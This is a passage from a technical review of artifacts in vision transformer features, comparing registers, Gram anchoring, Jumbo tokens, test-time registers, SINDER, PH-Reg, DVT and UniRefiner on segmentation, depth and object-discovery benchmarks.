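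Registers kept the patch norms stable through the full run, but the patch features still got worse. Segmentation performance began to decline after roughly 200,000 steps, even as ImageNet accuracy kept rising. The same pattern appeared in a ViT-g. Maps of one patch's similarity to all the others were smooth at 200,000 steps, but by 600,000 many unrelated patches had become similar to the chosen one. Patch tokens also grew steadily more similar to [CLS]. This resembles the background problem that Shi and colleagues describe more than it does outliers, since it involves the direction of many tokens rather than the norm of a few.

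The team's remedy is a further loss called Gram anchoring. It takes an earlier copy of the network, whose patch features were still good, and trains the current network to reproduce the similarities between patches that the copy finds:

L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖².

Each row of X_S is a patch token from the current network, scaled to length one, and X_G holds the corresponding tokens from the earlier copy. The products therefore contain the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. The loss lets the tokens change as long as these similarities stay the same. Applying it after a million steps improved results on dense prediction tasks within another 10,000 steps.

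A second problem was that a few coordinates became extremely large in every patch of every image, growing with depth and during training. Like the coordinate that is large in every MAE token, they don't make any patch stand out, so a map of norms can show no outliers.

These large coordinates can still distort comparisons between patches. Suppose two patch tokens have nothing in common except one coordinate with the value 60, and the rest of each token has a length of 30. Their cosine similarity is 60²/(60² + 30²) = 0.8. The team found that the final LayerNorm shrinks these coordinates considerably, and recommends applying it before using the output. For features from earlier layers, whose scales differ, it recommends batch normalization or principal component analysis instead.

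The large coordinates seem to matter during training but not afterward. Penalizing them during training lowered performance, but removing them from the finished model made no significant difference. The same could be true of outlier tokens in some models, so a network may have needed a feature to learn even if the feature can be safely removed after training.

DINOv3 does very well at object discovery despite these problems. The DINOv3 paper uses TokenCut, which, like LOST, finds an object by comparing patches without labels. On VOC 2007, DINOv3 reached a corloc of 66.1, compared with 61.1 for the small DINO model and 55.6 for DINOv2 ViT-g. The paper lists its DINOv2 model with four registers. If that is the version it tested, registers alone didn't bring DINOv2 up to the level of DINO, which agrees with the LOST results. DINOv3 also has Gram anchoring, more data, a larger network and a different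 way of encoding positions, so its score doesn't show how much each one contributed.

*Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) describes another kind of structure that registers don't target. Its experiments use an input with no content, so any pattern in the features must come from the network itself. The pattern spans a few dense directions in the feature space, whereas registers act on only a few tokens. A model with registers can therefore have no outlier norms and still produce features with similarities between patches that the image doesn't justify.

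### Adoption outside the DINO family

Registers are less common in caption-trained encoders. The public SigLIP 2 models have none, so Wu and colleagues added untrained registers to deal with the models' outliers.

*Xray-Visual Models* (2026), which covers a family of large encoders with CLIP-style training, is an exception. Its developers saw outlier tokens and added registers, and accuracy rose by 0.3% on ImageNet and 0.8% on Kinetics-700, a test of recognizing actions in videos. They don't report how the change affected dense prediction, where registers would be expected to help most. The small ImageNet gain is consistent with the nearly unchanged scores of the OpenCLIP model that Darcet and colleagues trained.

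### Small models and the Jumbo token

The case for registers is less clear in small models. In DeiT-III Small, Bach and colleagues found that registers removed only some of the high-norm tokens and improved performance modestly. The effect varied between images and tasks, for reasons they couldn't determine.

Fuller, Yassin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thicker and Quicker* that small models need more capacity for global information than registers provide. In a narrow network, every token is narrow, including [CLS], so they replace [CLS] with a single "Jumbo" token several times wider than a patch token.

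In the Small Jumbo model, a patch token has 384 coordinates and the Jumbo token has 2,304, six times as many. Before each attention layer, the network splits the Jumbo token into six ordinary tokens, which take part in attention like registers. Afterward, it rejoins them and passes the result through a separate, wider MLP. The six parts can therefore exchange information inside the MLP, while registers can do so only through attention. All layers share this MLP's weights to save memory. At the end, the classifier reads the entire Jumbo token.

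Fuller and colleagues compared this design with models that have 16 registers, the number that worked best for classification in their own tests. On ImageNet-1k, the Jumbo token was ahead by 13% in the Nano size, whose tokens have 128 coordinates, by 4% in Tiny and by 0.8% in Small. The smallest gain at any size was 0.1%. The advantage was larger on a version of ImageNet-21k with 10,450 classes:

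| Size | ImageNet-21k, registers | ImageNet-21k, Jumbo | ADE20k, registers | ADE20k, Jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | Not tested | Not tested | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Small | 41.5 | 44.6 | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| Base | 45.7 | 47.0 | 42.5 | 44.4 |

The Small Jumbo model has 88 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the one with registers, but runs at almost the same speed because its extra MLP processes only one token per image. The parameters alone don't explain the result. Widening every token of the Base register model until the model had slightly more parameters than the Jumbo version gave about the same accuracy, 47.1%, but the Jumbo version was 1.7 times as fast.

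Much of the improvement may come from passing all the global tokens to the classifier. When Fuller and colleagues removed the separate MLP from the Small model, it still scored 43.6% on ImageNet-21k, about two points above the model with registers. The main remaining difference is that this model passes its extra tokens to the classifier, while the model with registers discards them.

This differs from the finding that DINOv2's registers add nothing to a classifier, but Baxevanakis and colleagues trained their classifiers on a frozen network whose registers had never contributed directly to the loss. In the Jumbo model, the classification loss reaches the extra tokens throughout training, which favors storing information in them that [CLS] alone wouldn't hold. Extra tokens can evidently help a classifier if the network is trained with that classifier from the start.

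Fuller and colleagues also found no outlier tokens in the Jumbo models, while some remained in the models with registers. Registers likewise removed only some of the outliers in DeiT-III Small, although Darcet and colleagues report that they removed all of them in a larger DeiT-III. Jumbo's extra width might absorb the remaining outliers, or having the loss act directly on the extra tokens might be enough. Measuring patch norms in the Jumbo model without its separate MLP would help to decide between these explanations, because its extra tokens are no more powerful than registers. If that model had no outliers either, having the classifier use ordinary registers might make them work better in small models.

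## Adding a register to a trained model without training

Trained registers require a new pretraining run, which most users of a large model can't afford. Jiang and colleagues add a register to a finished model without changing its weights. They use the register neurons, the few MLP neurons that control where outliers form, to move the outliers from the image patches to an extra token.

### The procedure

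1. Find the model's register neurons. This takes one search per model.
2. Append an extra token to the input, with every coordinate set to zero.
3. Run the network. For each register neuron, take its highest activation on any token, assign that value to the extra token, and set the neuron to zero on all other tokens.
4. Discard the extra token at the output, as with a trained register.

Suppose a register neuron has activations of 0.2 on [CLS] and 0.1, 8, 0.3 and 6 on four patches. The edit sets its activation to 8 on the extra token and 0 everywhere else. If the neuron adds a vector w per unit of activation, the second patch would have received 8w and the fourth 6w without the edit. With the edit, the extra token receives 8w and the other tokens receive nothing from this neuron. The register neurons' vectors share a few large coordinates, so together they give the extra token a very high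 norm.

The extra token gets the largest activation, not the sum, so an image with six outliers ends up with one token with a very high norm. This could reduce the total attention that such tokens receive. If six equal outliers receive 90% of a token's attention, one alone would receive 60%. OpenCLIP's accuracy doesn't drop with the change, so the exact share may not matter much.

In both OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2-L, the bright spots disappeared from the attention maps. The token's starting value makes almost no difference. Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes on the register's final value in DINOv2-L and got 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet when it started from zeros, 84.6% from random values and 84.5% from the average patch. Probes on outlier patches in the unedited model also reached 84.5%, so the register seems to take over the patches' global information as well as their high norm.

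### Results for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP

Jiang and colleagues compared each edited model with the original and, for DINOv2, with the public version trained with four registers. The first three results come from linear probes and the last from object discovery with LOST on PASCAL VOC 2007:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k overlap | NYU depth error | LOST corloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 86.3 | 48.2 | 0.387 | 32.2 |
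| DINOv2-L, test-time register | 86.3 | 49.1 | 0.378 | 53.8 |
| DINOv2-L, trained registers | 86.7 | 49.1 | 0.382 | 56.2 |
| OpenCLIP | 77.4 | 40.2 | 0.603 | 30.8 |
| OpenCLIP, test-time register | 77.5 | 40.3 | 0.595 | 30.9 |

In DINOv2-L, the test-time register improves LOST results 90% as much as trained registers do. It also matches them on segmentation and does slightly better on depth estimation.

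Adding a register without training is a better test of what outliers do than comparing two separately trained models, because the original and edited versions have identical weights. Moving the outliers improves segmentation and depth estimation but leaves ImageNet accuracy unchanged, so the 0.4-point ImageNet gain in the model with trained registers probably comes from another difference between the two training runs. This fits the similar gains in DINOv2-S and DINOv2-B, which have no outliers to remove.

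OpenCLIP gains almost nothing on LOST because its value vectors already filter out the outliers. Its zero-shot ImageNet accuracy is unchanged, at 71.3% for ViT-B/16 and 76.4% for ViT-L/14. Zero-shot accuracy is a stricter test than a linear probe because no newly trained layer can compensate for a shift in the features.

The edit has a clearer effect on OpenCLIP's attention maps. Jiang and colleagues turned each model's last-layer [CLS] attention map into an object mask by applying a threshold, then compared the masks with annotations of 4,276 ImageNet photographs:

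| Model | Mean overlap | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 76.0 |
| OpenCLIP, test-time register | 40.0 | 74.2 |
| DINOv2-L | 38.3 | 87.6 |
| DINOv2-L, test-time register | 38.9 | 87.6 |
| DINOv2-L, trained registers | 33.9 | 91.4 |

OpenCLIP's overlap improves while its pixel accuracy falls. This can happen if the new mask covers more of the object but also more of the background. Suppose an object fills 30 of 100 patches. A mask that covers 10 object patches and 4 background patches gets 76 patches right, and its overlap is 10/34, or 29%. A mask that covers 24 object patches and 20 background patches gets only 74 right, but its overlap is 24/50, or 48%. The edited maps are therefore better at finding the object, but not at tracing its outline.

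### A smaller gain in an independent test

*Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* includes an independent test of the method on DINOv2-L. It uses TokenCut, which builds a graph of the similarities between patches and cuts it into two groups, one of which should be the object. The test-time register helps much less here (the scores are corloc):

| Dataset | Original | Test-time register | Trained registers |
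|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | 46.4 | 49.2 | 58.9 |
| VOC 2012 | 51.7 | 53.7 | 63.0 |
| COCO 20k | 38.8 | 41.9 | 48.2 |

The test-time register provides only 18% to 33% of the gain from trained registers, compared with at least 90% in the LOST results on the same three datasets.

One reason may be that TokenCut compares patches by cosine similarity, so the very long keys that can distort LOST's results have less effect, leaving less distortion to correct. That fits the original model's higher score with TokenCut but doesn't explain why trained registers still add 12.5 points on VOC 2007.

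The choice of features could explain more of the difference between the LOST and TokenCut results. Each model's LOST score is the best of 12, from three kinds of vector in each of four layers. The TokenCut test used only the last layer's keys, which may not be the edited model's best features. The model with trained registers also comes from a different training run, so its keys may be better for reasons unrelated to outliers. Running both methods on the same set of features would help separate these explanations. Until then, the claim that the edited model nearly matches the one with trained registers is well supported for LOST and linear probes, but not for object discovery in general.

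### One register is usually enough

Jiang and colleagues also divided the register neurons at random among several test-time registers. In the last layer of DINOv2-L, they compared the registers' combined contribution to the attention output with that of a single register. The cosine similarity was 0.998 with two registers and 0.985 (an angle of about 10 degrees) with five. The attention maps looked almost the same.

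This agrees with the results for trained registers, where one register was enough to remove the visible artifacts. It also fits the idea that registers mainly supply a constant attention bias, since one token can do that as well as five.

Merging a trained model's four registers into one, as described earlier, gave a lower similarity of 0.834. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the network never produced the merged vector itself. The lower similarity may just mean that this is a crude way to merge registers.

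### Replacing the register with a constant

A test-time register moves the outliers from the image tokens to an extra token, which still has a very high norm. Such large values make quantization less accurate.

Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 with an attention bias, which replaces the register token with a fixed key and value in each attention head. The model kept its original zero-shot accuracy, had no outliers, and produced attention maps as clean as those with a test-time register.

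The biases take very little storage. A bias in every layer of a Base model takes about 18,000 numbers, since each of the 12 layers needs 768 numbers for the key and 768 for the value across all heads.

The attention bias learned during training in *DINOv3* left some high-norm patches in place. The test-time version likely differs because it switches off the neurons that create outliers. A trained bias only makes outliers less necessary, and the network can still learn to form them.

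The constant's success also agrees with Parodi and colleagues' finding that average registers worked as well as an image's own registers. But Jiang and colleagues tried the test-time bias only on classification, so the test-time register currently has better support for segmentation or depth estimation.

### Vision-language models

Language models that use a CLIP encoder can inherit its outliers. Jiang and colleagues added a test-time register to the encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B but didn't pass the register to the language model.

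The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and no single score changed by more than 0.8 points. The language model's attention maps had bright spots on outlier patches when it answered a question, and adding the register made attention fall more clearly on the relevant parts of the image. The maps are easier to read as a result, but the evidence is a set of example images, so it is unknown how much better they explain the model's answers.

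Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *YARD*, do pass the register to the language model, and use it to reduce hallucination, in which a model describes things that aren't in the image. Their method runs two versions of the language model's later layers. The clean version receives the patch tokens, the register and the text. The degraded version loses the patch tokens after an early-to-middle layer (layer 10 in LLaVA-1.5-7B) and continues with only the register and the text. The method then combines their scores for each possible next word:

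ℓ = (1 + α)ℓ_clean − αℓ_degraded.

With α = 1, a word that scores 6 in the clean version and 4 in the degraded one gets a final score of 8, while a word that scores 3 and 5 gets 1. The method therefore penalizes words that score higher when the model lacks a detailed view of the image.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image fell from 10.5% to 6.5%. The average time rose from 2.6 to 3.2 seconds, less than for similar methods that run the whole model twice. Hallucination also fell in five other model families, including Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-NeXT.

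These results are weaker evidence about the register itself. Removing the patches and keeping only the text reduced the share of absent objects to 7.0%, close to the 6.5% with the register. This difference may not mean much, because the share ranged from 6.2% to 7.1% when Chen and colleagues varied the number of registers from 1 to 32. The register had a clearer advantage on yes-or-no questions about which objects are present, with an F1 score (which balances missed objects against false alarms) of 85.9, compared with 84.2 for text alone.

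Even that advantage may not come from the vision encoder. The register follows the patches in the language model's input, so it can collect information from them through attention in the layers before the split. An ordinary extra token in the same position might work just as well. Replacing the register with such a token, or with a register from another image, would test whether its original content matters.

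### Choosing settings for a new model

The main practical difficulty is that each model needs its own norm cutoff, range of layers and number of neurons. Jiang and colleagues set these by hand after examining where the norms jump. They worked mostly with CLIP-type models and DINOv2-L, and didn't test DeiT-III, for which trained registers more than double the LOST score. DeiT-III would be a good model to try next, since any large gain would be easy to detect.

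*Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* criticizes the manual choices and proposes a way to automate some of them. For a weight matrix W and its usual input z, it calculates

‖Wz‖ / ‖Wz̃‖,

where z̃ is a random vector of the same length as z. A ratio near 1 means that W treats its usual input like a random one. A high ratio means that W amplifies the input strongly, which tends to happen in the layers where outliers emerge. The method selects the layers with the highest ratios and sets the outlier cutoff from the median and spread of the token norms. It then picks the most active neurons.

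This method replaces the fixed norm cutoff and the manual search for a layer, but users still have to choose how many layers, tokens and neurons to select. The resulting registers slightly improved an image generator, lowering its FID (a measure of the difference between generated and real images) from 20.5 to 20.1. This result tests the selection method only indirectly, because a useful summary of the image could help the generator even if the method missed some register neurons.

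A single search can also be incomplete. In SigLIP 2, Wu and colleagues had to repeat the search on the edited model to remove a second group of outliers. Applying the method twice improved the images from a generator trained on the encoder's features.

### Editing only the last layer's attention

A simpler approach is to leave the outliers alone and reduce how much [CLS] attends to them. Nakamura, Nozawa and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Clustering with Artifacts Attenuation via Inference-Time Attention Engineering*, did this in the last layer of DINOv2. They split the patches into two groups by whether the length of their query vectors exceeded a fixed threshold, and treated the smaller group as artifacts. In every attention head, they then replaced the [CLS] attention score of each artifact with the lowest score of any patch.

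For example, if four patches have scores of 2, 1, 6 and −1 and the third is an artifact, its score becomes −1. Its share of the attention among these patches falls from 97% to 3%.

This method finds attention artifacts, which may not be outlier tokens. The researchers could separate artifacts from other tokens even in DINOv2-B, where the distribution of output norms has only one peak. The artifacts in that model have query vectors with small norms, like the unusual tokens that Baxevanakis and colleagues found in the last block of DINOv2-S.

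Nakamura and colleagues tested the edit by clustering images with k-means, using only the final [CLS] token. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of three model sizes and four datasets, by 1.4 points on average. Most of the gain came from STL-10, where the Base model improved from 75.7% to 82.8% and the Large model from 65.8% to 70.5%. Nearest-neighbor classification on ImageNet improved by about 0.1 points or less.

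ViT-g gained at most 0.5 points on any of the clustering datasets, even though it has the clearest outliers. By the last layer, its outliers have influenced the other tokens for more than 20 layers, and Lappe and Giese found that [CLS] is nearly final one layer before the last. Editing the last layer is therefore too late to undo much of the outliers' influence.

The edit also can't improve segmentation, depth estimation or LOST, because it changes only what [CLS] receives and leaves the patch tokens and their keys unchanged. It is simpler, though, because it needs no extra token and no search for neurons.

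Even in models trained with registers, reducing [CLS] attention to the registers in the last layer raised clustering accuracy by an average of 1.6 points across the three larger sizes. Attention to registers in that layer is evidently not always useful, at least for grouping images by their [CLS] tokens.

### Correcting the keys instead of the outliers

*Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* proposes another edit that needs no training, and its results suggest that outliers cause only part of DINOv2's trouble with object discovery. The researchers give the model an image of random noise and find the directions in which the last layer's keys still form smooth patterns across the patches. They then shrink those directions in the keys of real images:

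f̃ = f − Σⱼ (1 − αⱼ)(vⱼ · f)vⱼ, with αⱼ = √(m/λⱼ).

Here f is a patch's key and each vⱼ is one of the patterned directions, scaled to length one. λⱼ is the variance of the noise image's keys along that direction, and m is the median variance along the remaining directions. If a direction has 100 times the median variance, the edit shrinks the key's component along it to a tenth.

On VOC 2007, the corloc with TokenCut changed as follows:

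| DINOv2 size | Original | Trained registers | Corrected keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40.7 | 43.3 | 63.4 |
| Base | 47.7 | 49.0 | 65.4 |
| Large | 46.4 | 58.9 | 65.5 |

Small and Base have no outlier tokens, yet they gain 22.7 and 17.7 points from the correction. Most of the gap between them and the original DINO, which scores about 68.5 in the same test, must therefore have a cause other than outliers. Trained registers help substantially only in Large, the only size in the table with outliers.

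The correction affects many more directions than the few coordinates that make a token an outlier. In DINOv2-B, it shrinks 62 of 768 directions, and shrinking only the first four lowers the score to 43.2. Moving outliers into a register leaves most of this pattern in place, which may be why the test-time register helped TokenCut so little. Applying both edits to DINOv2-L would show whether their benefits are additive.

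## Repairing a trained model by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a compromise between pretraining a model again with registers and editing its activations at every run. It changes some of the weights once, using thousands of unlabeled images instead of millions. The available methods are based on different ideas of what the fault is: a few tokens with very high norms, a pattern fixed to the patch grid, or anything in the features that does not move with the image.

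### SINDER: smoothing the outliers where they start

Wang and colleagues built SINDER on their finding that the weights of DINOv2 ViT-g predict the direction of its outlier tokens. Let νᵢ be the predicted direction at layer i, scaled to length one. For each training image, SINDER works through the layers in order:

1. Give every patch token x the score l = |x · νᵢ| / ‖x‖. This is the cosine of the angle between the token and the predicted direction, ignoring its sign, so a token's length doesn't affect it.
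2. Count a token as defective if its score lies more than four standard deviations from the image's average. If the layer has fewer than three such tokens, go to the next layer.
3. At the first layer with three or more, compute a target for each defective token, which is a weighted average of the 3 by 3 block of tokens around it. The weights are proportional to exp(−l/0.1), multiplied by a Gaussian that favors the closest tokens.
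4. Adjust the ten layers leading up to this one to reduce the average distance between the defective tokens and their targets. Then take the next image.

The exponential weighting keeps outliers from serving as targets for each other. A neighbor with a score of 0.1 gets e⁸, or about 3,000, times the weight of a neighbor with a score of 0.9. Training stops once at least 75% of the last 500 images have at most two defective tokens in every layer.

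SINDER changes very few numbers. It writes each weight matrix as W = USVᵀ, keeps U and V fixed, and trains only the singular values in S. A 1,536 by 1,536 matrix has about 2.4 million entries but only 1,536 singular values. The query and key matrices stay as they were. Wang and colleagues found that these limits are essential:

| What SINDER may change | ImageNet nearest-neighbor accuracy | ADE20k overlap |
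|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 83.53 | 48.83 |
| Singular values and biases, all layers | 6.64 | 13.77 |
| Singular values except in queries and keys, all layers | 80.12 | 45.53 |
| The same, 15 layers at a time | 82.81 | 49.85 |
| The same, 10 layers at a time | 83.51 | 51.11 |
| The same, 5 layers at a time | 83.53 | 50.61 |

The collapse in the second row could come from the biases, from the query and key matrices, or from both, since that version trained all of them.

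The repaired model's singular values are mostly smaller than the original model's, and they changed most in layers 5 to 25. The outliers emerge around layer 15, within that range, so the result supports the idea that large singular values help produce them.

The whole repair takes 30,000 ImageNet images and about six hours on one V100, an older type of GPU. Wang and colleagues compared the repaired ViT-g with the original and with the public version trained with registers:

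| Test | Original | Trained registers | SINDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potsdam-3, unsupervised segmentation (STEGO) | 67.0 | 61.0 | 70.3 |
| Cityscapes, unsupervised segmentation (CAUSE) | 31.4 | 33.3 | 35.6 |
| VOC 2012, unsupervised segmentation (CAUSE) | 55.8 | 48.9 | 62.9 |
| ADE20k, linear probe | 48.8 | 49.0 | 51.1 |
| NYU depth error, linear probe | 0.370 | 0.367 | 0.337 |
| NYU depth error, DPT decoder | 0.242 | 0.234 | 0.249 |
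| ImageNet accuracy, linear probe | 86.5 | 87.1 | 86.3 |

STEGO and CAUSE use frozen features to sort patches into classes without labels. Potsdam-3 is a set of aerial photographs with three classes. The low score for trained registers on Potsdam-3 doesn't mean their features are poor, because a linear layer trained with labels on the same task did best with registers (80.0, against 77.4 for SINDER and 76.5 for the original). The researchers also chose some of STEGO's settings separately for each model. On Potsdam-3, the original and register models had the same settings, while the repaired model had different ones. The CAUSE results are more convincing because all three models used the default settings.

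SINDER and registers both remove the outliers, but SINDER raises the ADE20k score by 2.3 points and registers raise it by only 0.2. Part of SINDER's gain may therefore come from making ordinary tokens smoother, since they pass through the same weights that are trained to make outliers resemble their neighbors. Applying the same loss to randomly chosen ordinary tokens would show how much this smoothing contributes. SINDER's advantage disappears with DPT, a larger depth decoder, perhaps because it can compensate for a few bad tokens.

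Wang and colleagues tested SINDER only on DINOv2 ViT-g, and its detection rule may not suit every model. The rule uses a cutoff of four standard deviations from the average, and at most one in sixteen values in any list can lie beyond that, so SINDER can't flag more than about 6% of an image's tokens at one layer. That is enough for ViT-g, where about 2% of tokens are outliers, but not for a model with many more.

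### PH-Reg: averaging over shifted copies

In *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe PH-Reg, short for "post hoc registers". The method starts with two copies of a trained model, a frozen teacher and a student with 16 new register tokens. It doesn't need a predicted direction or a norm threshold.

For every training image, the method makes ten views: the original and nine copies, each shifted by up to 15% of the image's width and height and mirrored with 50% probability. Blank space fills the gaps left by shifting. The teacher processes each view, and the method moves the resulting patch features back to where their content sits in the original image, then averages the features at each location. The student receives only the original image and learns to match these averages in both direction and length.

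To see why averaging helps, write the teacher's feature for one piece of sky in view v as s + aᵥ, where s describes the sky and aᵥ is whatever artifact falls on it in that view. The average over n views is

s + (1/n) Σ aᵥ.

If an artifact falls on this piece of sky in only one of ten views, averaging the views reduces it to a tenth of its strength. An artifact that followed the sky would appear in all ten views and keep its full strength. Averaging therefore weakens both patterns fixed to the grid and spots that move unpredictably, because both land on different content when the image shifts. Ro and colleagues showed with one-patch shifts that CLIP's outliers move unpredictably.

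Averaging across views is sensitive to extreme values. An outlier in ViT-g has a norm of about 434, so if it appears in one of ten views, it adds a vector of length about 43 to the average, nearly as long as an ordinary token. Taking the median of each coordinate, or averaging after LayerNorm, would reduce the problem. Chen and colleagues did not encounter it in DINOv2 because they used the Base model, which has no outlier tokens.

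Averaging also does little to remove a fixed pattern that changes slowly across the image, because small shifts in both directions leave it almost unchanged. Mirroring cancels a gradient from left to right, but PH-Reg never flips images vertically, so a gradient from top to bottom mostly remains.

Training updates the registers and the student's position embeddings, patch embedding layer and last transformer block. It runs for 100 epochs on four GPUs. A single register brought the student much closer to its target, and increasing the number from 4 to 8 or 16 added little.

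Chen and colleagues tested PH-Reg on open-vocabulary segmentation, in which a model labels each patch by comparing its vector with text vectors for the class names. With OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, PH-Reg reached an average overlap of 41.9 on eight benchmarks, compared with 32.2 for MaskCLIP, the student's starting point. MaskCLIP uses the same CLIP weights but takes its patch features from the value vectors of the last attention layer.

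Most of this gain may come from the CLIP teacher's use of NACLIP rather than from registers. NACLIP changes the last layer so that patches attend more to their neighbors, and it alone scores 39.4 without training. Copying the teacher could therefore account for 7.2 of the 9.6 points, leaving 2.4 for averaging and registers. Training a student on a single unshifted view from the NACLIP teacher would separate these effects.

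### Denoising Vision Transformers: a pattern fixed to the grid

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, make a stronger assumption about artifacts. Their method, DVT, treats the network's output as a sum of three parts:

ViT(x) ≈ f(x) + g(E_pos) + h(x, E_pos).

Here f describes the image x, g depends only on the position embeddings E_pos, and h is a remainder that depends on both. The term g is a static artifact that stays at the same grid positions in every image.

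There is good evidence that DINOv2's output contains a fixed pattern that doesn't depend on the image. An input of zeros produced much the same pattern as a photograph, and in a video the pattern stayed in place while the scene changed. A DINOv2 model trained without position embeddings didn't have it. The pattern also appeared in Small and Base models without extreme norms, so it isn't the same as the outlier tokens in the larger models.

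DVT first cleans the features of one image at a time. It takes 768 random crops of the image and learns two maps to jointly reproduce the features of every crop. One map holds the content at each point in the image, and the other holds a fixed vector for each grid position. The method can separate the two because the same content appears at many grid positions. Halfway through, it freezes the position map and also starts fitting what the two maps don't explain.

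This takes 100 to 160 seconds per image, so the 10,000 images in the main experiments would need roughly 280 to 440 hours if processed one after another. PH-Reg's averaging takes less than 0.2 seconds per image. In a second stage, DVT trains one extra transformer block to predict the clean features from the raw ones, which takes about two hours on eight GPUs. The original network doesn't change, and users can switch the block off.

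In an ablation on DINOv2, modeling the static pattern improved nearest-neighbor segmentation on VOC 2012. The raw features scored 65.4. Combining the crops without a position map raised this to 67.8, and adding the map raised it to 70.8. More than half of the improvement thus came from separating out the static pattern, and the rest came from combining many views.

### Static and moving artifacts

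Chen and colleagues compared DVT with PH-Reg on four Base models, using linear probes for segmentation. DFN-CLIP is a CLIP-type model trained on automatically filtered image–text pairs.

| Model | VOC, original | VOC, DVT | VOC, PH-Reg | ADE20k, original | ADE20k, DVT | ADE20k, PH-Reg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 73.88 | 74.74 | 75.32 | 35.78 | 36.39 | 38.07 |
| OpenCLIP | 71.31 | 71.03 | 73.25 | 37.68 | 36.69 | 39.32 |
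| DFN-CLIP | 71.98 | 70.47 | 72.97 | 36.81 | 35.77 | 39.15 |
| DINOv2 | 84.13 | 85.43 | 84.85 | 47.82 | 48.86 | 48.66 |

PH-Reg improves all four models. DVT does slightly better on DINOv2 but makes OpenCLIP and DFN-CLIP worse. PH-Reg also lowers the depth error in every model, most in DINOv2, where it falls from 0.457 to 0.431.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference by saying that artifacts are static in DINOv2 but not in CLIP. Segmentation scores are only indirect evidence for this, since the two methods differ in many other ways. More direct evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who measured how strongly patch features depend on grid position. On a scale from 0 to 1, the dependence was 0.44 for DINOv2, 0.34 for DeiT-III and 0.11 for a CLIP model. A method that subtracts a fixed pattern therefore has little to remove from the CLIP model and may take away something useful.

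Yang and colleagues reported that CLIP improved from 40.5 to 41.1 on ADE20k. However, their checkpoint was an OpenCLIP model that had been further trained on ImageNet labels, so the result doesn't directly contradict the losses in the table.

The training loss probably explains much of the difference. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* measures how much of a model's response to random noise is a fixed pattern that repeats from one noise image to the next. In the last layer's keys, the share is 0.75 for DINOv2-B and 0.67 for MAE-B but only 0.20 for DINO-B. The paper also compares two Small models that differed only in whether they were trained with a masked-patch loss. The pattern stayed strong in the last block of the model with this loss and was much weaker in the other. Training an existing iBOT model for 20,000 more steps without the loss also weakened the pattern.

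This makes sense because a hidden patch gives the network no content, so the network has to rely on the patch's position and surroundings. CLIP has no such loss and should behave more like DINO. The study covers only self-supervised models, so running the noise test on CLIP would help check this. DeiT-III is harder to explain because its features depend on position even though its training includes no patch-level loss.

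At Base size, DINOv2 has a strong static pattern but no outlier tokens, while OpenCLIP has outliers and probably little static pattern. The two are therefore separate faults, and fixing one needn't fix the other. In DINOv2 ViT-g, the repeating share is 0.65 without registers and still 0.48 with them. This may be why DVT improves even models trained with registers. It raised the ADE20k score of the Base version from 48.2 to 49.3.

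The static pattern also seems to cause much of DINOv2's trouble with object discovery. When Yang and colleagues ran LOST with feature norms to pick out the object, their denoiser, DVT, raised the corloc of DINOv2-B on VOC 2007 from 30.8 to 58.0, although this model has no outliers to remove. The gain depends on which features the discovery method reads. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* found that DVT lowered the same model's score from 47.7 to 40.2 when TokenCut used the last layer's keys. Yang and colleagues trained DVT on the final output and warn that it doesn't clean intermediate features.

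### Artifacts with low norms

Chen and colleagues found that artifact tokens in OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP generally have lower norms than the patches around them, while those in DFN-CLIP and DINOv2 have higher norms. After training with PH-Reg, token norms vary less in both groups.

This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who found high-norm outliers in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. The two groups may be looking at the same patches at different points in the network. PH-Reg takes its CLIP features from the last layer's value vectors, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the tokens with high output norms in OpenCLIP-B have value vectors with unusually low norms. The same patch could therefore have a very high norm in the residual stream and a low norm in the features PH-Reg uses. Measuring both norms for each patch would show whether this happens. DFN-CLIP would be the most informative model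 to include, because its artifacts have high norms even though its training objective is nearly the same.

The DINOv2 result also needs careful interpretation. Chen and colleagues used DINOv2-B, whose token norms form a single group, so a token can easily have a norm "higher than the surrounding patches" without being an outlier.

A search for high norms could therefore miss bad tokens in CLIP, depending on which features it examines. SINDER's score ignores the norm, but someone would first have to show that its predicted direction matches the artifacts in CLIP. PH-Reg doesn't need this check, because averaging works on any artifact that doesn't move with the image content, unless the artifact's norm is so large that it dominates the average.

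### When many tokens are bad

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *UniRefiner*, argue that earlier repairs are too narrow for very large models. They call a token "spurious" if it fails to describe its own location, whatever its norm, and distinguish three kinds:

- **Fixed-pattern tokens** closely resemble a token from an unrelated image.
- **Global proxies** describe the whole scene. To find them, the method joins the image to an unrelated one and looks for tokens that resemble tokens in the other half, but don't resemble any token when the unrelated image is processed alone.
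- **Hijacked tokens** receive little attention from other tokens, while attention overwrites their own content with that of more distinctive neighbors.

By this count, over 40% of the tokens are spurious in EVA-CLIP-8B, a caption-trained model with 8 billion parameters. The figure depends on the thresholds, and a token that receives little attention hasn't necessarily lost its content.

UniRefiner surrounds the image with patches of random noise, which serve as registers. It trains the image tokens to copy the original model's good tokens and the registers to copy the spurious ones. Training on 5,000 images for about 20 minutes on eight H100 GPUs raised EVA-CLIP-8B's ADE20k score from 42.5 to 51.9. DINOv2 ViT-g improved much less, from 49.1 to 50.6.

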